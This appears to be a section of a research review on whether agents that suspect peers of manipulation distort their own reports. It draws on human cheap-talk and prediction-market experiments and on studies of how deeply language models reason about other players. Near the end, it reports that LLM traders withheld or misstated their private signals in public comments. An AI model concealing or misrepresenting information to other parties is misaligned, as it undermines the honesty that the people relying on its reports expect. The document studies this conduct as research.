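*Lying Aversion, Lobbying, and Context in a Strategic Communication Experiment* (Minozzi and Woon, 2012) describes the closest human counterpart to the averaging model. Two senders saw a target between −100 and 100 and simultaneously sent messages to a receiver, who then chose a number. One sender wanted that number to be up to 50 points below the target, and the other wanted it to be up to 50 points above. Neither knew the size of the other's bias, and the receiver knew only that the two biases were in opposite directions. Receivers tended to choose a number near the average of the two messages. The 66 senders played 24 or 32 rounds, with new random partners each round, and saw everyone's messages and targets after each one.

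With a receiver who averages, a sender's best message depends on the rival's. Let *S* be the size of the sender's own bias and *E* the amount by which the sender expects the rival to exaggerate the other way. By Rausser and colleagues' rule for averaged reports, someone who doesn't mind lying should exaggerate by 2*S* + *E*. If lying is unpleasant, the best exaggeration becomes

λ(2*S* + *E*),

where λ lies between 0 and 1 and is smaller for people who dislike lying more. This is the earlier averaging formula for two agents with a bias added, and λ equals 1/(1 + 4*c*).

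Minozzi and Woon used each sender's experience of rivals over the previous five rounds as a stand-in for *E*. Their estimates for the sessions with neutral labels are below, next to the best replies.

| | Best reply if lying is costless | Best reply with λ = 0.43 | Estimate at the start | Estimate in round 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra exaggeration per point of own bias | 2 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
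| Extra exaggeration per point of rivals' past exaggeration | 1 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| Exaggeration unrelated to either, left sender | 0 | 0 | 4 points | 41 points |
| Exaggeration unrelated to either, right sender | 0 | 0 | 9 points | 27 points |

At the start, a sender whose rivals had exaggerated by 10 points more exaggerated by about 4 points more in return, less than half of what would have cancelled the rivals' influence. A single value of λ, about 0.43, accounts for both early responses, so this partial compensation may have been a sensible response from people who disliked lying rather than a mistake.

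Later rounds are harder to explain that way. If senders had simply stopped minding the lies, their responses should have climbed towards 2 and 1, but neither changed significantly. Instead, senders added an extra amount of exaggeration that was unrelated to their own bias or to what their recent rivals had done. Minozzi and Woon suggest that each sender may have exaggerated a little more than others seemed to, so that the exaggeration accumulated from round to round. This would mean that senders were anticipating others' exaggeration, but only roughly.

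The same estimates give a rough idea of how a sender with no bias, a case the experiment's random draw allowed, would have reported. Rivals typically exaggerated by about 45 points. Early in a session, an unbiased sender facing them would have shaded their report by some 23 to 28 points in the opposite direction, less than the 45 needed to compensate fully. However, these rivals really did exaggerate, and the experimenters did not assign beliefs about them. Senders formed their own beliefs from the opponents they happened to face, so their suspicion moved together with their rivals' actual conduct.

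One part of the experiment came closer to changing only beliefs. In two of the six sessions, the instructions called the senders "lobbyists" and stated that legislators do not always know whether lobbyists have an interest in telling the truth. In a 2010 Gallup poll, 61% of respondents had rated lobbyists' honesty as low or very low. The label raised the early response to a sender's own bias from 0.88 to about 1.25, but the difference had disappeared by the last round.

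The label could have made senders expect more lies from their rivals, or made their own lies feel more acceptable. If it had worked by making them suspicious of rivals, senders should have exaggerated more whatever their own bias was, because a higher *E* adds the same amount in every case. Minozzi and Woon found no significant increase of that kind, and no significant change in how senders responded to rivals' past exaggeration. The test is weak because only two sessions used the label. Still, the label is the closest thing here to an operator's warning about untrustworthy peers, and there is little sign that people compensated in response.

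Minozzi and Woon's next study, *Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming* (2016), is stronger evidence against a large anticipation effect. It again paired senders who did not know each other's exact preferences. Exaggeration grew over time until communication broke down, but senders responded less than they should have to their own private information and to their opponents' past behaviour. Models of iterated reasoning, such as level-k, and models of learning from experience each explained only part of the exaggeration. The researchers conclude that senders know they must exaggerate but use a naive and understated rule to do it.

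This is a problem for the level-k account, in which people should change how much they shade their own reports when they expect different reports from others. People who exaggerate out of fixed habit would do roughly the same whether they faced an honest rival or a dishonest one. The habit could still involve some anticipation if the mere presence of a rival triggers it. Experimenters can test this by adding and removing the rival.

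In *The limited value of a second opinion*, Minozzi and Woon (2019) varied the number of senders and the size and direction of their biases. Senders' messages differed between conditions, so people did not ignore the situation altogether. But receivers extracted the same amount of information in every condition, so they did no better with two senders than with one, even when the senders were competing. The amount was also more than equilibrium theory predicts. Minozzi and Woon again attribute this to simple exaggeration, which receivers recognised and corrected for. The result gives developers little reason to hope that a second biased sender will keep the first one honest.

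Receivers may do better if each adviser has no reason to mislead them on at least one question. In *Communication with multiple senders*, Vespa and Wilson (2016) told two experts the best policy on each of two issues. In the simplest treatment, the first expert shared the decision-maker's interests on one issue and the second did on the other. The decision-maker knew this and had to pick the one correct combination out of 129,600. Just under a quarter of the choices were exactly right, and many more were close.

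A large majority of experts exaggerated only in the direction of their own interest. In this treatment, that means they told the truth about an issue in which they had no stake, even though the other expert had an obvious reason to exaggerate. Decision-makers gave all the weight on each issue to the expert without a stake, so in terms of the averaging model, an honest expert had nothing to cancel. Lai, Lim and Wang (2014), in *Experimental Implementations and Robustness of Fully Revealing Equilibria in Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, tested a smaller game of the same type, in which each sender's truthfulness gives the other a reason to be truthful. Their subjects also behaved as predicted when each sender shared part of the receiver's interests, but less reliably when the researchers removed some of that overlap.

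When Vespa and Wilson rotated the biases so that both experts had a stake in both issues, the experts kept exaggerating towards their own interests. The decision-makers could still have worked out the right answer by comparing the recommendations across issues, but they treated each issue separately. Within each issue, they allowed for bias reasonably well. If the experts were biased in opposite directions, decision-makers took a weighted average that favoured the less biased one. If both were biased in the same direction, decision-makers often took the less exaggerated recommendation and subtracted a fixed amount, which is about one step of discounting applied to two speakers instead of one.

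### Penalties for lying under competition

Senders in these experiments were biased, so their exaggeration is weak evidence about how agents that are trained or paid to be honest would behave. Agranov, Dasgupta and Schotter (2022), in *Trust Me*, created honest types artificially. Each seller had a product with a 40% chance of being high quality and told a buyer whether it was good. A seller who sold a bad product earned 21 points and the buyer got nothing. If the buyer refused to buy, both got 5. The experimenters fined some types of seller 20 points for lying, and some types paid a further penalty for misleading a buyer who had believed them. The fine corresponds to *c* in the averaging model.

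In sessions with one seller per buyer, the penalties made sellers lie far less. In other sessions, two sellers competed for each buyer, and the one the buyer passed over earned nothing. Sellers with bad products lied more in these sessions, even when they faced high penalties. Buyers did not notice the change. They believed the messages about as much as they did without competition, bought more often, and ended up with bad products more often. Both buyers and sellers earned less on average than they did without competition.

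Suspicion of a rival could produce this. With a 20-point fine, a seller with a bad product earns at most 1 point by lying, so without a rival it is better to tell the truth and earn 5. With a rival, an honest seller earns the 5 only if the rival also admits to a bad product and the buyer chooses the honest seller. If buyers always buy from a seller who claims high quality, lying is better when the seller expects the rival to make that claim more than 75% of the time. Since 40% of products are good, this means expecting the rival to lie about at least 58% of the bad ones. A seller who wrongly expected that much lying would lie even though the rival was honest.

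However, if even 7% of buyers turned the product down after hearing that it was good, the fine would make lying a losing choice whatever the rival did. Agranov and colleagues also point out that in equilibrium none of the sellers with high penalties should lie. They attribute the lies to sellers' fear that the buyer would choose someone else. They asked sellers what they thought buyers would believe, but not what they expected of the rival. The treatment also introduced a rival, a risk of earning nothing and a reason for suspicion all at once. It therefore shows that competition can weaken an artificial commitment to honesty, but not how much of that effect came from expecting the other seller to lie.

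It also cannot separate strategy from imitation. When sellers compete, a rival's lie makes lying more profitable and may also make it feel more acceptable, and either effect would increase lying. A dice game like the one Lafky and colleagues used could separate the two, because other people's reports don't affect what one's own report earns. If people in that game lied more after hearing that others lie, strategy could not be the reason.

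Receivers sometimes do adjust for inflated messages. Agranov and colleagues contrast the buyers' failure to adjust with an experiment by Casella and colleagues, in which competing senders promised receivers a share of a sum of money. Competition inflated the promises there too, but receivers mostly allowed for it and acted as they had before, so the inflation was harmless, much like the relabelling that Morris calls innocuous. One possible reason for the difference is that receivers can see a promised amount rise, while a seller who can only say "high" or "low" gives the buyer no sign that the word has become less informative. If so, a forecaster's inflated probability would be easier to correct than an inflated yes or no.

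These experiments provide little evidence about whether people shade their reports to protect their reputations, because most were designed to exclude that motive. Partners were anonymous and changed from round to round. In the written explanations that Lafky and colleagues collected, no sender mentioned how they would look to others.

People thus commonly discount what interested speakers tell them, usually by a step or two, and they react to rival speakers only weakly and by rules of thumb. Minozzi and Woon's early estimate, a response of 0.42 between two senders, corresponds to a *c* of about 0.35. In an averaged ensemble, five honest forecasters with that value, each suspecting the other four of adding ten points, would each report about 4 points low. The group's answer would fall by 4 points if all five did this and by less than 1 point if only one did. Pure accuracy-seekers would each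 report 40 points low. The estimate may be too high for suspicion based only on a warning, because the senders in that experiment had watched their opponents exaggerate.

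## Experiments and field trials on suspected manipulation in prediction markets

The senders in those games faced rivals who really were biased. To isolate the effect of suspicion, an experimenter needs honest people who suspect manipulation that isn't happening, and a comparison group with no reason to suspect it. Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021) created both groups in a laboratory market in *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets*. They also had different people trade and act on the prices, so they could see which of them reacted to suspicion.

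### A market with absent manipulators

Choo and colleagues ran 14 sessions, each with eight traders, four managers and 14 rounds. In each round, one of three equally likely states was true. Four traders received a clue that ruled out one of the false states, and the other four received a clue that ruled out the other. A trader needed both clues to be certain of the true state.

For two minutes, the traders bought and sold three securities, one for each state. The security for the true state then paid 10 units of experimental money and the others paid nothing. The managers saw the price of every completed trade and voted for one of three policies or for the status quo. The policy that matched the true state earned each manager 400 units, either of the other two policies cost each manager 400, and the status quo paid each 100. A manager therefore had to be at least 62.5% sure of a state before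 voting for its policy.

Two of the eight traders were potential manipulators. In some rounds they had the same interests as everyone else. In the rest, each of them earned 1,000 units if the managers adopted the policy for the state those two knew was false. In seven sessions, everyone learned at the start of each round whether the manipulators were active. In the other seven, only the two manipulators learned this, and everyone else knew only that the chance was 50%. All the sessions used the same sequence of states and manipulated rounds.

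The unannounced rounds without manipulators come close to the definition of the anticipation effect. Six honest traders suspected two others who were also honest in that round. The six also cared about the group's answer, because the right policy earned them 400 units, while their starting cash and securities were worth only 250. The match is not exact, because traders responded to one another during the round, so the peers' trades were not held fixed.

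### What the honest traders did

| | No manipulators, announced | No manipulators, suspected | Manipulators, announced | Manipulators, suspected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True state's security had the highest price | 93% | 95% | 75% | 68% |
| Votes for the policy with the highest price | 89% | 76% | 59% | 58% |
| Votes for another policy | 8% | 11% | 30% | 21% |
| Votes for the status quo | 2% | 13% | 11% | 21% |

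When traders falsely suspected manipulation, the true state's security still had the highest price about as often as when everyone knew that the market was free of manipulation. But prices were less accurate. Without suspicion, 45% of closing prices were within one unit of what the security turned out to be worth, compared with 29% under false suspicion. This difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.39), though with seven sessions in each condition, only a large difference would have been significant.

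Choo and colleagues suggest that suspicious traders were reluctant to learn from prices, which would be discounting. They compared the prices with two benchmarks. If traders learn all they can from prices, the true security should end at 10 and the others at 0. If each trader relies only on a private clue, all three should end at 5, because every security has some traders who give it an even chance of paying. The first benchmark fitted better in 34 of 42 markets without suspicion and in 28 of 42 markets with suspicion. This, too, is weak evidence of discounting.

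Some closing prices were too high and others too low. The averaging model predicts errors in both directions when agents expect shading but don't know its direction, and these traders could not tell which security a manipulator would push. The prices don't show whether any trader also compensated, because a trade made to offset a suspected push looks the same as one made out of doubt.

Real manipulators did more damage. They bid for a security they knew was worthless, which the four traders in the other group could not tell apart from the true one. Only the two honest traders who had the same clue as the manipulators could work out which security was true, and they bought it while the two manipulators bought the false one. The closing prices of these two securities still differed significantly when everyone knew that manipulators were active, but not when traders only suspected it. Choo and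 colleagues take this as a sign that honest traders can resist manipulation slightly better if they know about it.

### What the managers did

Under false suspicion, a manager who always backed the state with the highest-priced security would have earned an average of 374 units per round. The managers' actual votes were worth 237, or 37% less. Even in rounds announced as free of manipulators, their votes were worth 9% less than this strategy would have earned, so suspicion does not explain the whole loss. Most of the increase in the loss under false suspicion came from managers who switched to the status quo.

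The managers trusted the prices too little, even though they had been told correctly how likely manipulation was. Some caution was reasonable, since they could not know which rounds were free of manipulation. But across all the unannounced rounds, including the manipulated ones, the highest price indicated the true state about 80% of the time, well above the 62.5% that a manager needed. Always following it would have earned 242 units on average.

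In the manipulated rounds, the managers' votes were worth less than the 100 units the status quo would have paid, because many of them voted against the leading price. This was usually a mistake when the lead was large. In manipulated markets where the highest price was at least four times the next highest, the state with the highest price was the true one in 25 of 28 cases.

### Why other experiments disagree

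In an earlier experiment, reported in *Information aggregation and manipulation in an experimental market*, Hanson, Oprea and Porter (2006) gave some traders a bonus that rose with the median price. The others knew that these traders wanted a high price and allowed for this, so the manipulation had no effect on accuracy.

Traders can offset a manipulator in a market without being dishonest. A trader who thinks an asset is worth 40 and sees a manipulator bid 50 can sell, which is profitable and moves the price towards the trader's own belief. An agent in an ensemble that averages its members' reports has to misreport to offset a manipulator.

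In *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets*, Deck, Lin and Porter (2011) found the opposite of the 2006 result. Eight traders bought and sold an asset worth either 0 or 100, and each had a private signal that was right two thirds of the time. Forecasters watched the market and invested according to how likely they thought each value was. In one session, a manipulator who knew the true value joined the market in 16 of the 20 rounds. The manipulator held a third of all the cash and earned money only when forecasters invested in the wrong value.

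In two sessions without manipulators, the correlations between the average price and the best estimate from all eight signals were 0.69 and 0.59. In the session with manipulators, the correlation was 0.02, even though the traders knew that a manipulator might be active. One of the sessions without manipulators had just as much cash, so extra cash does not explain the drop.

Differences in design probably explain most of the conflict between these results. In the 2006 experiment, everyone knew which way the manipulators would push the price, so the other traders could correct for the bias. The manipulator in Deck and colleagues' market wanted forecasters to be wrong, so traders who did not know the true value could not know which way the manipulator would push. Traders in Choo and colleagues' market could not know the direction either.

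The other difference is what manipulation costs the manipulator. The manipulators in the 2006 experiment bore their own trading losses, and Deck and colleagues point out that each could leave the expensive trades needed to move the price to the others. The manipulator in Deck and colleagues' experiment worked alone and had no stake in trading profits. Choo and colleagues' manipulators did bear their losses, but these were small compared with the 1,000 units they could win. No experiment has varied these features one at a time, so it is unclear which matters more.

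Manipulators in Deck and colleagues' market made a trading profit in almost 70% of the rounds in which they were active, at the honest traders' expense. They took part in 57% of trades but placed only 22% of the bids and offers, which left some information in the unaccepted orders. The five best-paid forecasters in that session relied on the balance between bids and offers, while the five worst-paid followed the prices.

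The session also included four rounds with no active manipulator, although the traders did not know this. In three, the asset was worth 100 and the average price was 60, compared with about 72 for such assets in the clean sessions. In the fourth, the asset was worth nothing and the average price was 56, compared with about 61 in the clean sessions. Both averages are closer than those in the clean sessions to 50, the price a trader with no information would pay, as one would expect if suspicious traders learned less from one another. But four rounds with one group of traders are very little evidence.

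### Markets outside the laboratory

Many economists have argued that manipulation fails in real markets because other traders quickly reverse it. In a 1998 racetrack experiment by Camerer, the effect of large bets on the odds disappeared within about 20 minutes, though Camerer had cancelled the bets by then. Prices reverted much more slowly in Rasooly and Rozzi's field experiment on Manifold. They moved prices up by five percentage points in some markets and down by five in others, creating a ten-point gap between the two groups. Later trades had closed 25% of the gap after a week, 31% after 30 days and a little over 40% after 60 days.

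Markets with at least the median number of traders recovered faster, closing 33% of the gap in the first week, compared with 17% in the rest. A smaller trial in 110 markets that used a currency redeemable for dollars gave broadly similar results, so the persistence does not seem to be specific to play money.

Rasooly and Rozzi's model suggests why corrections are incomplete. In the model, each trader's belief is a weighted average of a private estimate and the current price. Simulated markets with 11 traders undo about 40% of a five-point push when traders put no weight on the price, and none of it when they adopt the price as their belief. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Smart, Mark and colleagues, 2026) likewise finds in simulations that a rich, biased trader distorts prices for longer when the others follow the price or learn slowly.

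The earlier examples involve only honest peers, so they don't show how suspicion can help. Traders who distrust a price movement correct it faster if a manipulator caused it, but they ignore useful information if an honest trader did. Which effect matters more depends on how common manipulation is.

Some of the best data on suspected manipulation come from Polymarket, a prediction market that records every trade on a public blockchain. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) studies a contract that pays $1 if the price of Bitcoin is at least as high at the end of a five-minute window as it was at the start. Someone who holds the contract can try to win by trading Bitcoin itself just before the window closes. This differs from shading a forecast because it changes the outcome being forecast.

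After the contract launched in February 2026, the imbalance between buying and selling on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, rose by about 50% in the last ten seconds of each window. Part of the resulting price movement reversed within the next ten seconds, which suggests that the trades carried little information about Bitcoin. When an unusually large burst of trading went against a side that Polymarket's traders thought at least 90% likely to win, that side lost 34% of the time, compared with 1% in ordinary windows.

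These figures do not measure how many windows people manipulated. Dai and colleagues label the 10% of windows with the largest final bursts as manipulated, which is a conventional cutoff. They classify a wallet as a manipulator if it took part in at least five of those windows and made at least $2,000 in them overall. Of about 243,000 wallets, 821 met both criteria, and together they gained $8.2 million in two months. Because the rule depends on profit, it may include some lucky traders and will miss manipulators who lost money.

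If one peer in 300 is dishonest, hearing "yes" from a random peer should raise an agent's belief from 50% to 79.8%, according to the discount formula for a peer who might always say "yes". That is almost the 80% it would reach if every peer were honest. But manipulators trade far more than most people. In a later period, the wallets that met the same criteria accounted for 11% of the contract's trading volume. If the agent treats 11% of what it hears as worthless, its belief should rise to only 74%. A warning about manipulators therefore matters more to an agent that watches the flow of money than to one assessing a single unknown trader.

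The right level of suspicion can also change quickly. In August 2026, Polymarket began settling the contract on an average price, and from the middle of that month the average covered 60 seconds. A push in the last ten seconds then had a sixth of its former effect on the settlement price. Large bursts against a strong favourite succeeded 2.5% of the time, compared with 2.0% in ordinary windows. An agent that had learned to distrust this contract in the spring would have been mostly wrong to distrust it by the autumn.

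In Dai and colleagues' account, suspicion can also make traders stop reporting, a response the earlier models lack. In the last ten seconds of undecided windows, the volume of orders waiting near the current price on Polymarket fell by about 64% relative to nearly decided windows. They argue that professional traders withdrew for fear of dealing with a manipulator. Traders may also have withdrawn because an undecided contract is about to jump to $0 or $1, which makes it risky to quote even if everyone is honest. If Dai and colleagues are right, a suspicious forecaster that is free to abstain may do so, and the group then loses its information.

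### Reporters and readers

In Choo and colleagues' data, the whole loss from false suspicion came from how the managers read the prices. The traders' reaction to suspicion did not make prices less useful, since a manager who always followed the highest price would have earned slightly more under suspicion (374 units) than without it (343). Yet the value of the managers' actual votes fell from 312 to 237 under suspicion.

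The forecasters in Deck and colleagues' experiment also responded differently to prices when manipulators were present. In the sessions without manipulators, they raised their investment by 4 to 6 points when recent prices rose by 10. In the session with manipulators, novices raised theirs by about 1 point, former traders raised theirs by about 4, and former forecasters lowered theirs by 1. The distrust was justified because the prices were uninformative, but it didn't help them much. The two experienced groups did no better than guessing, and the novices tended to invest in the wrong value.

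People may distrust markets even when they have good reason to trust them. Choo and colleagues cite an experiment by Maciejovsky and Budescu (2020) in which some participants had an incentive to mislead the rest. Markets combined people's information better than group discussions did, yet both the participants and outside observers said they trusted the discussions more.

One likely reason for the difference between traders and managers is that a market limits the damage a suspicious trader can do. If one trader sells a correctly priced security out of mistrust, another can profit by buying it, and the price recovers, but nobody can trade against a manager who ignores the price. An ensemble that averages sealed reports also lacks this protection, so its agents may not stay as steady as the traders did. In a market, a developer warning about possible manipulation should worry more about how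 the warning affects the system that acts on the price than how it affects the traders.

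## How deeply language models reason about other players

The traders and managers in those experiments were people. Language models can show an anticipation effect only if their expectations about their peers change their own answers. Researchers have mostly tested this with games in which the best move depends on how many steps ahead the other players think. These games measure depth of reasoning, which is only one part of suspicion.

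### Guesses that change with the opponent

Kim (2025), in *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, had 28 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google play the two-thirds guessing game. Each model played 50 times under each of three prompts, which described the other players as humans, as "other AI models" or as "AI models like you". There were no other players, so only the description could change the guesses.

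Kim classed 21 of the models as adjusting consistently to their opponents. These models' median guess was 20 against humans, close to a level-2 player's guess of 22, and 0 against AIs, which is the equilibrium. Most of the other seven models were older or smaller. GPT-3.5 Turbo, for example, typically guessed 50 regardless of its opponents.

Kim calls this adjustment "self-awareness", but the test requires much less. A model only has to treat "humans" and "AI models" differently, which it could learn from text about either. Kim also concludes that the 21 models rank themselves above other AIs, but the evidence is weaker. The median gap between the two AI prompts was zero, so the ranking rests mainly on averages, which were lower for "AI models like you" in 20 of the 21 models, usually by a few points or less.

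Players can also guess low for reasons other than respect for their opponents' reasoning. In Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025), *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, 72 students played the game in groups of three. They guessed 29 on average against other students and 23 against two language models, ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2. Students who chose 0 against the models cited the models' reasoning ability and, unexpectedly, their willingness to cooperate. If all three players choose 0, they tie and split the prize. Both models chose 50, so the students' expectations were wrong, but any guess below 50 would still have won.

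The models in Kim's experiment also seem to have overestimated their peers. If all 28 had played each other using their average guesses against AIs, the overall average would have been 8.6 and the winning number 5.8, but twelve of the models typically guessed 0. A false belief about peers therefore changed these models' answers without the peers doing anything. This resembles the anticipation effect, except that the belief was about how deeply peers reason, not whether they shade their reports.

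### Separating reasoning from recall

The guessing game is well known, so a model may give 22 or 0 because those answers were in its training data. Kader and Lee changed the target from two thirds of the average to four thirds, so that each step of reasoning raises the guess, from 50 to 67, 89 and 100. Their estimate of the average number of steps fell from 4.4 to about 1 for OpenAI's o1 and from 2.5 to 0 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. Both models had correctly answered questions about the rules and the best replies, so they understood the new version. Kader and Lee suggest that the models had trained mostly on versions in which the numbers go down.

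Many familiar games also share a flaw with the earlier averaging example, in which a report of 100 could come from several levels. Zhang and Sarkar state a condition that rules this out. Let *a*ₖ be the action of a level-*k* player. A game can measure depth up to level *K* only if

*a*ⱼ ≠ *a*ₖ for all levels 0 ≤ *j* < *k* ≤ *K*.

A negotiation game that earlier researchers used fails this test. Suppose two players claim items from a pool of ten and get what they claim only if their claims total no more than ten. If a level-0 player claims six, a level-1 player claims the remaining four, and a level-2 player claims six, just as the level-0 player did.

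Zhang and Sarkar built four games that meet the condition up to level 9 or 10. In the newest, five players form a ring and each picks a whole number from 1 to 20. A player earns that number, plus 10 if it is exactly 3 below the left neighbour's number, plus 3 if it is exactly 7 above the right neighbour's. A level-0 player picks 20, and the next three levels pick 17, 14 and 11. Against neighbours who pick 11, choosing 8 earns 18 points but choosing 18 earns 21, so a level-4 player picks 18. Levels 5 to 9 pick 15, 12, 19, 16 and 13. A model that only continues the pattern of subtracting 3 will wrongly answer 8 at level 4.

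The other three games are altered versions of known games. Their answers form an almost regular series, which a model could extend without reasoning about the other player. In the money request game, players choose a number from 50 to 70 and earn that amount, with a bonus of 24 for being exactly 2 below the opponent and a smaller bonus for being 1 below. In the auction, both players pay their bids, from 0 to 10, and the higher bidder wins 12. In the demand game, two players claim shares of 20.

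Four models played each game at ten target levels. In one condition, the prompt described how deeply the opponent reasoned. In the other, the model had to infer the depth from 30 of the opponent's past moves, which it could look up. The table gives the percentage of trials in which the model chose exactly the right action, first with the depth described and then with it inferred. The second percentage comes from the least noisy histories.

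| Model | Money request | Auction | Demand | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.0 / 81.0 | 54.0 / 14.0 | 49.0 / 2.0 | 41.1 / 61.1 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 91.0 / 90.5 | 92.5 / 10.0 | 83.5 / 1.0 | 86.0 / 64.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 88.5 / 90.0 | 87.5 / 14.0 | 88.0 / 2.5 | 71.1 / 65.6 |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 89.5 / 80.5 | 91.0 / 18.0 | 86.5 / 0.5 | 86.7 / 55.0 |

When the prompt gave the depth, three of the models were right in 71% to 93% of trials, and only Gemma's accuracy fell noticeably at the deepest levels. Sonnet 4.6 was usually exactly one level short from level 5 onwards. The prompts also changed at level 5, from describing the opponent in ordinary language to naming its level, so Sonnet may have miscounted the named levels. These later prompts also included the rule that each level replies to the one below, so success at levels 5 to 10 shows that a model can carry out a long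 procedure when given explicit instructions.

A model's written reasoning about its opponent's next move almost always implied the same depth as the move it then made. Its mistakes came from taking too many or too few steps of reasoning, not from replying badly at any one step. In games like these, where a model has no reason to hide its thinking, an experimenter can apparently learn what it expects of its peers by reading its reasoning.

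Accuracy fell sharply in the auction and the demand game when models had to infer their opponent's depth of reasoning, but the scoring probably explains much of the drop. The simulated opponents made random errors, but an answer counted as correct only if it was the best reply to an opponent who made none. Under Zhang and Sarkar's settings, an auction opponent whose level of reasoning implies a bid of 4 makes that bid about 63% of the time, and bids 5 about 23% of the time and 6 about 9%. A bid of 5 counts as correct, but against this opponent it earns 4.0 on average, less than the 4.9 that a bid of 6 earns. The models were within one level of the answer scored as correct in 78% to 90% of auction trials.

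In the demand game, the opponent errs by choosing lower numbers, so the best reply to its mix of usual and mistaken choices is mostly two or three below the scored answer. A model that read the history perfectly would therefore fail most of these trials. The same problem affects the deepest level of the money request game, where the models chose 70 in 64 of 80 trials even though they had almost always identified the opponent's usual choice of 52. The scored answer is 50, but 70 earns more against an opponent who errs about a quarter of the time. The table is therefore weak evidence that models misjudge the players they observe. In the money request game, where errors mattered least, three of the four models did about as well or better from past moves than from a description, while DeepSeek scored nine points lower.

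### Whether models revise their expectations

An agent that wrongly suspects its peers could change its mind as it watches them. Teo (2026) argues in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* that language models instead retrieve a fixed level of reasoning for each type of game and keep to it. Teo tested Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters in a public goods game. Four players each receive 20 tokens in each of ten rounds, and every token a player puts into a shared pot returns 0.4 tokens to each of the four. In the human comparison data, contributions fell by 0.91 tokens per round, while the models' contributions rose by an average of 0.13 to 0.24 tokens per round, depending on model size. The largest model almost always kept contributing even when the prompt identified the last round.

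When a prompt stated what the others contributed on average, the same model gave 0.47 to 0.70 tokens more for each extra token in that average, roughly as people do. It could act on an expectation given in the prompt, but it did not seem to revise its expectations based on the play it saw. If forecasting models behave similarly, they could keep acting on an operator's false warning about their peers even after seeing much evidence that the peers are honest.

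However, the level-k interpretation of these results is doubtful. A contributed token returns only 0.4 tokens to the player who gave it, so a self-interested player at any level above 0 should contribute nothing. Because all those levels share one action, the game fails Zhang and Sarkar's condition. Flat contributions show that the models did not adjust, but not at what level they reasoned. Teo also tested only one family of older models, and cites a benchmark by Affonso in which larger models did stop cooperating in the last round. Kader and Lee found clear adjustment in the guessing game. When their models saw the average after each of ten rounds, all but Gemini 1.5 got close to the equilibrium, including in the four-thirds version.

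*CHBench* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2025) estimated levels from 30 rounds of play in each of 15 two-player games. Its six language models, which included GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, had average levels of 0.7 to 1.1 under the level-k model and 0.4 to 1.2 under the cognitive hierarchy model. These are below the 1.5 that Camerer and colleagues suggested for people. The ranking also differed between the two, with Llama first under level-k and third under the cognitive hierarchy. Giving the language models a record of earlier rounds raised every estimate, which again suggests that they can use what they observe. Discussing the game with an adviser of the same model type lowered every estimate except DeepSeek's.

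Liu and colleagues also report that a model's reasoning level hardly varied with its opponent, which seems to conflict with Kim's results. But their basic prompt did not describe the opponent or list its earlier moves, so the models could not adjust to it. The prompt also required a single number with no explanation, which may have kept the estimated levels low.

### AI traders who must read each other's prices

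Agents in a market have to work out what others know from how they act. Galanis ran a first wave of 1,772 markets in January 2026, with eight language models trading in twelve teams of three. Three signals, each equally likely to be yes or no, determined the answer to a question about a company's profits, and the traders together always had enough information to know it. They took turns for three, six or nine rounds.

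In the easy version, each trader sees one signal, and the answer is yes if at least two signals are yes. If the first trader sees a yes, it should move the price to 0.75. The next trader can infer that signal from the price and, if it also sees a yes, move the price to 1.

The hardest version is based on a well-known logic puzzle. The answer is yes only if exactly two of three signals are yes, and each trader sees a different two. In Galanis's markets all three signals were yes, so the right answer was no. Each trader saw two yeses and at first had to put the chance of a yes answer at 50%. The opening trader therefore left the price at 0.5, from which the others could infer that it had not seen two noes. The middle trader also left the price at 0.5. The last trader should then infer that its own missing signal is a yes. If that signal were a no, the middle trader would have seen one yes and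 one no, inferred from the opening price that the signal it couldn't see was a yes, and moved the price to 1. Since the middle trader didn't do so, the last trader should move the price to 0.

| Version | Condition for "yes" | Median probability on the right answer, first wave | Markets ending within 0.1 of the truth, four most capable first-wave teams | Same, frontier models of April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
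| Easy | At least two signals are yes (all three were) | Almost 1 | 66% | 81% |
| Medium | All three are yes (one was no) | Almost 1 | 87% | 100% |
| Hard | All three are yes (they were) | 0.73 | 44% | 51% |
| Very hard | Exactly two are yes (all three were) | 0.5 | 22% | 17% |

Galanis compares this pattern with the limit of about two steps of reasoning that experimenters often find in people. Longer markets and an instruction to plan ahead did not significantly change accuracy. The starting price mattered only in the hardest version.

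The later wave consisted of 576 markets with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These models did better in every version except the hardest, where they were confidently wrong less often but failed to reach a clear answer more often. In that version, 10% of their markets ended with a confident wrong answer and 66% ended near 0.5, compared with 30% and 38% across all the first-wave teams.

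Traders may produce a price near 0.5 because they cannot work out what the others know and honestly report their uncertainty, or because they could work it out but refuse to trust one another. An experimenter who warns AI traders about manipulation and finds the price stuck at 0.5 therefore needs an unwarned group facing the same problem, to rule out the difficulty of the inference as the cause.

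### What the traders told each other

In half of the market designs, traders could also post public comments. Three truthful comments would have revealed the answer, yet allowing comments did not significantly improve accuracy, even though the harder markets left plenty of room for improvement. Traders may have kept their signals to themselves, or they may have disbelieved or ignored what others posted, but Galanis measured only what traders posted.

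Public comments averaged 40 words, against 83.5 for private notes. To measure concealment more directly, Galanis had Gemini 3 Flash judge whether each comment revealed the trader's signal, withheld it or stated the opposite. Traders were more open in rounds 3, 6 and 9, when some of the markets ended. They were more open in round 6 even in markets they knew would last nine rounds. The two traders who went earlier in each cycle showed little or no increase in openness on their own last turns, when honesty could no longer hurt them. Galanis concludes that the models were not planning ahead, although the same trader always took the turns in rounds 3, 6 and 9.

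In another 1,728 markets, the prompt summarized the first wave's results, including the finding that public comments had not affected accuracy. The summary did not improve accuracy, but it widened the gap between private and public messages by about 15 words and more than doubled the odds of a less truthful comment. This result does not measure suspicion, because learning that comments made no difference is not the same as learning that other traders lie. The models may have seen no benefit in being open.

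### Depth without suspicion

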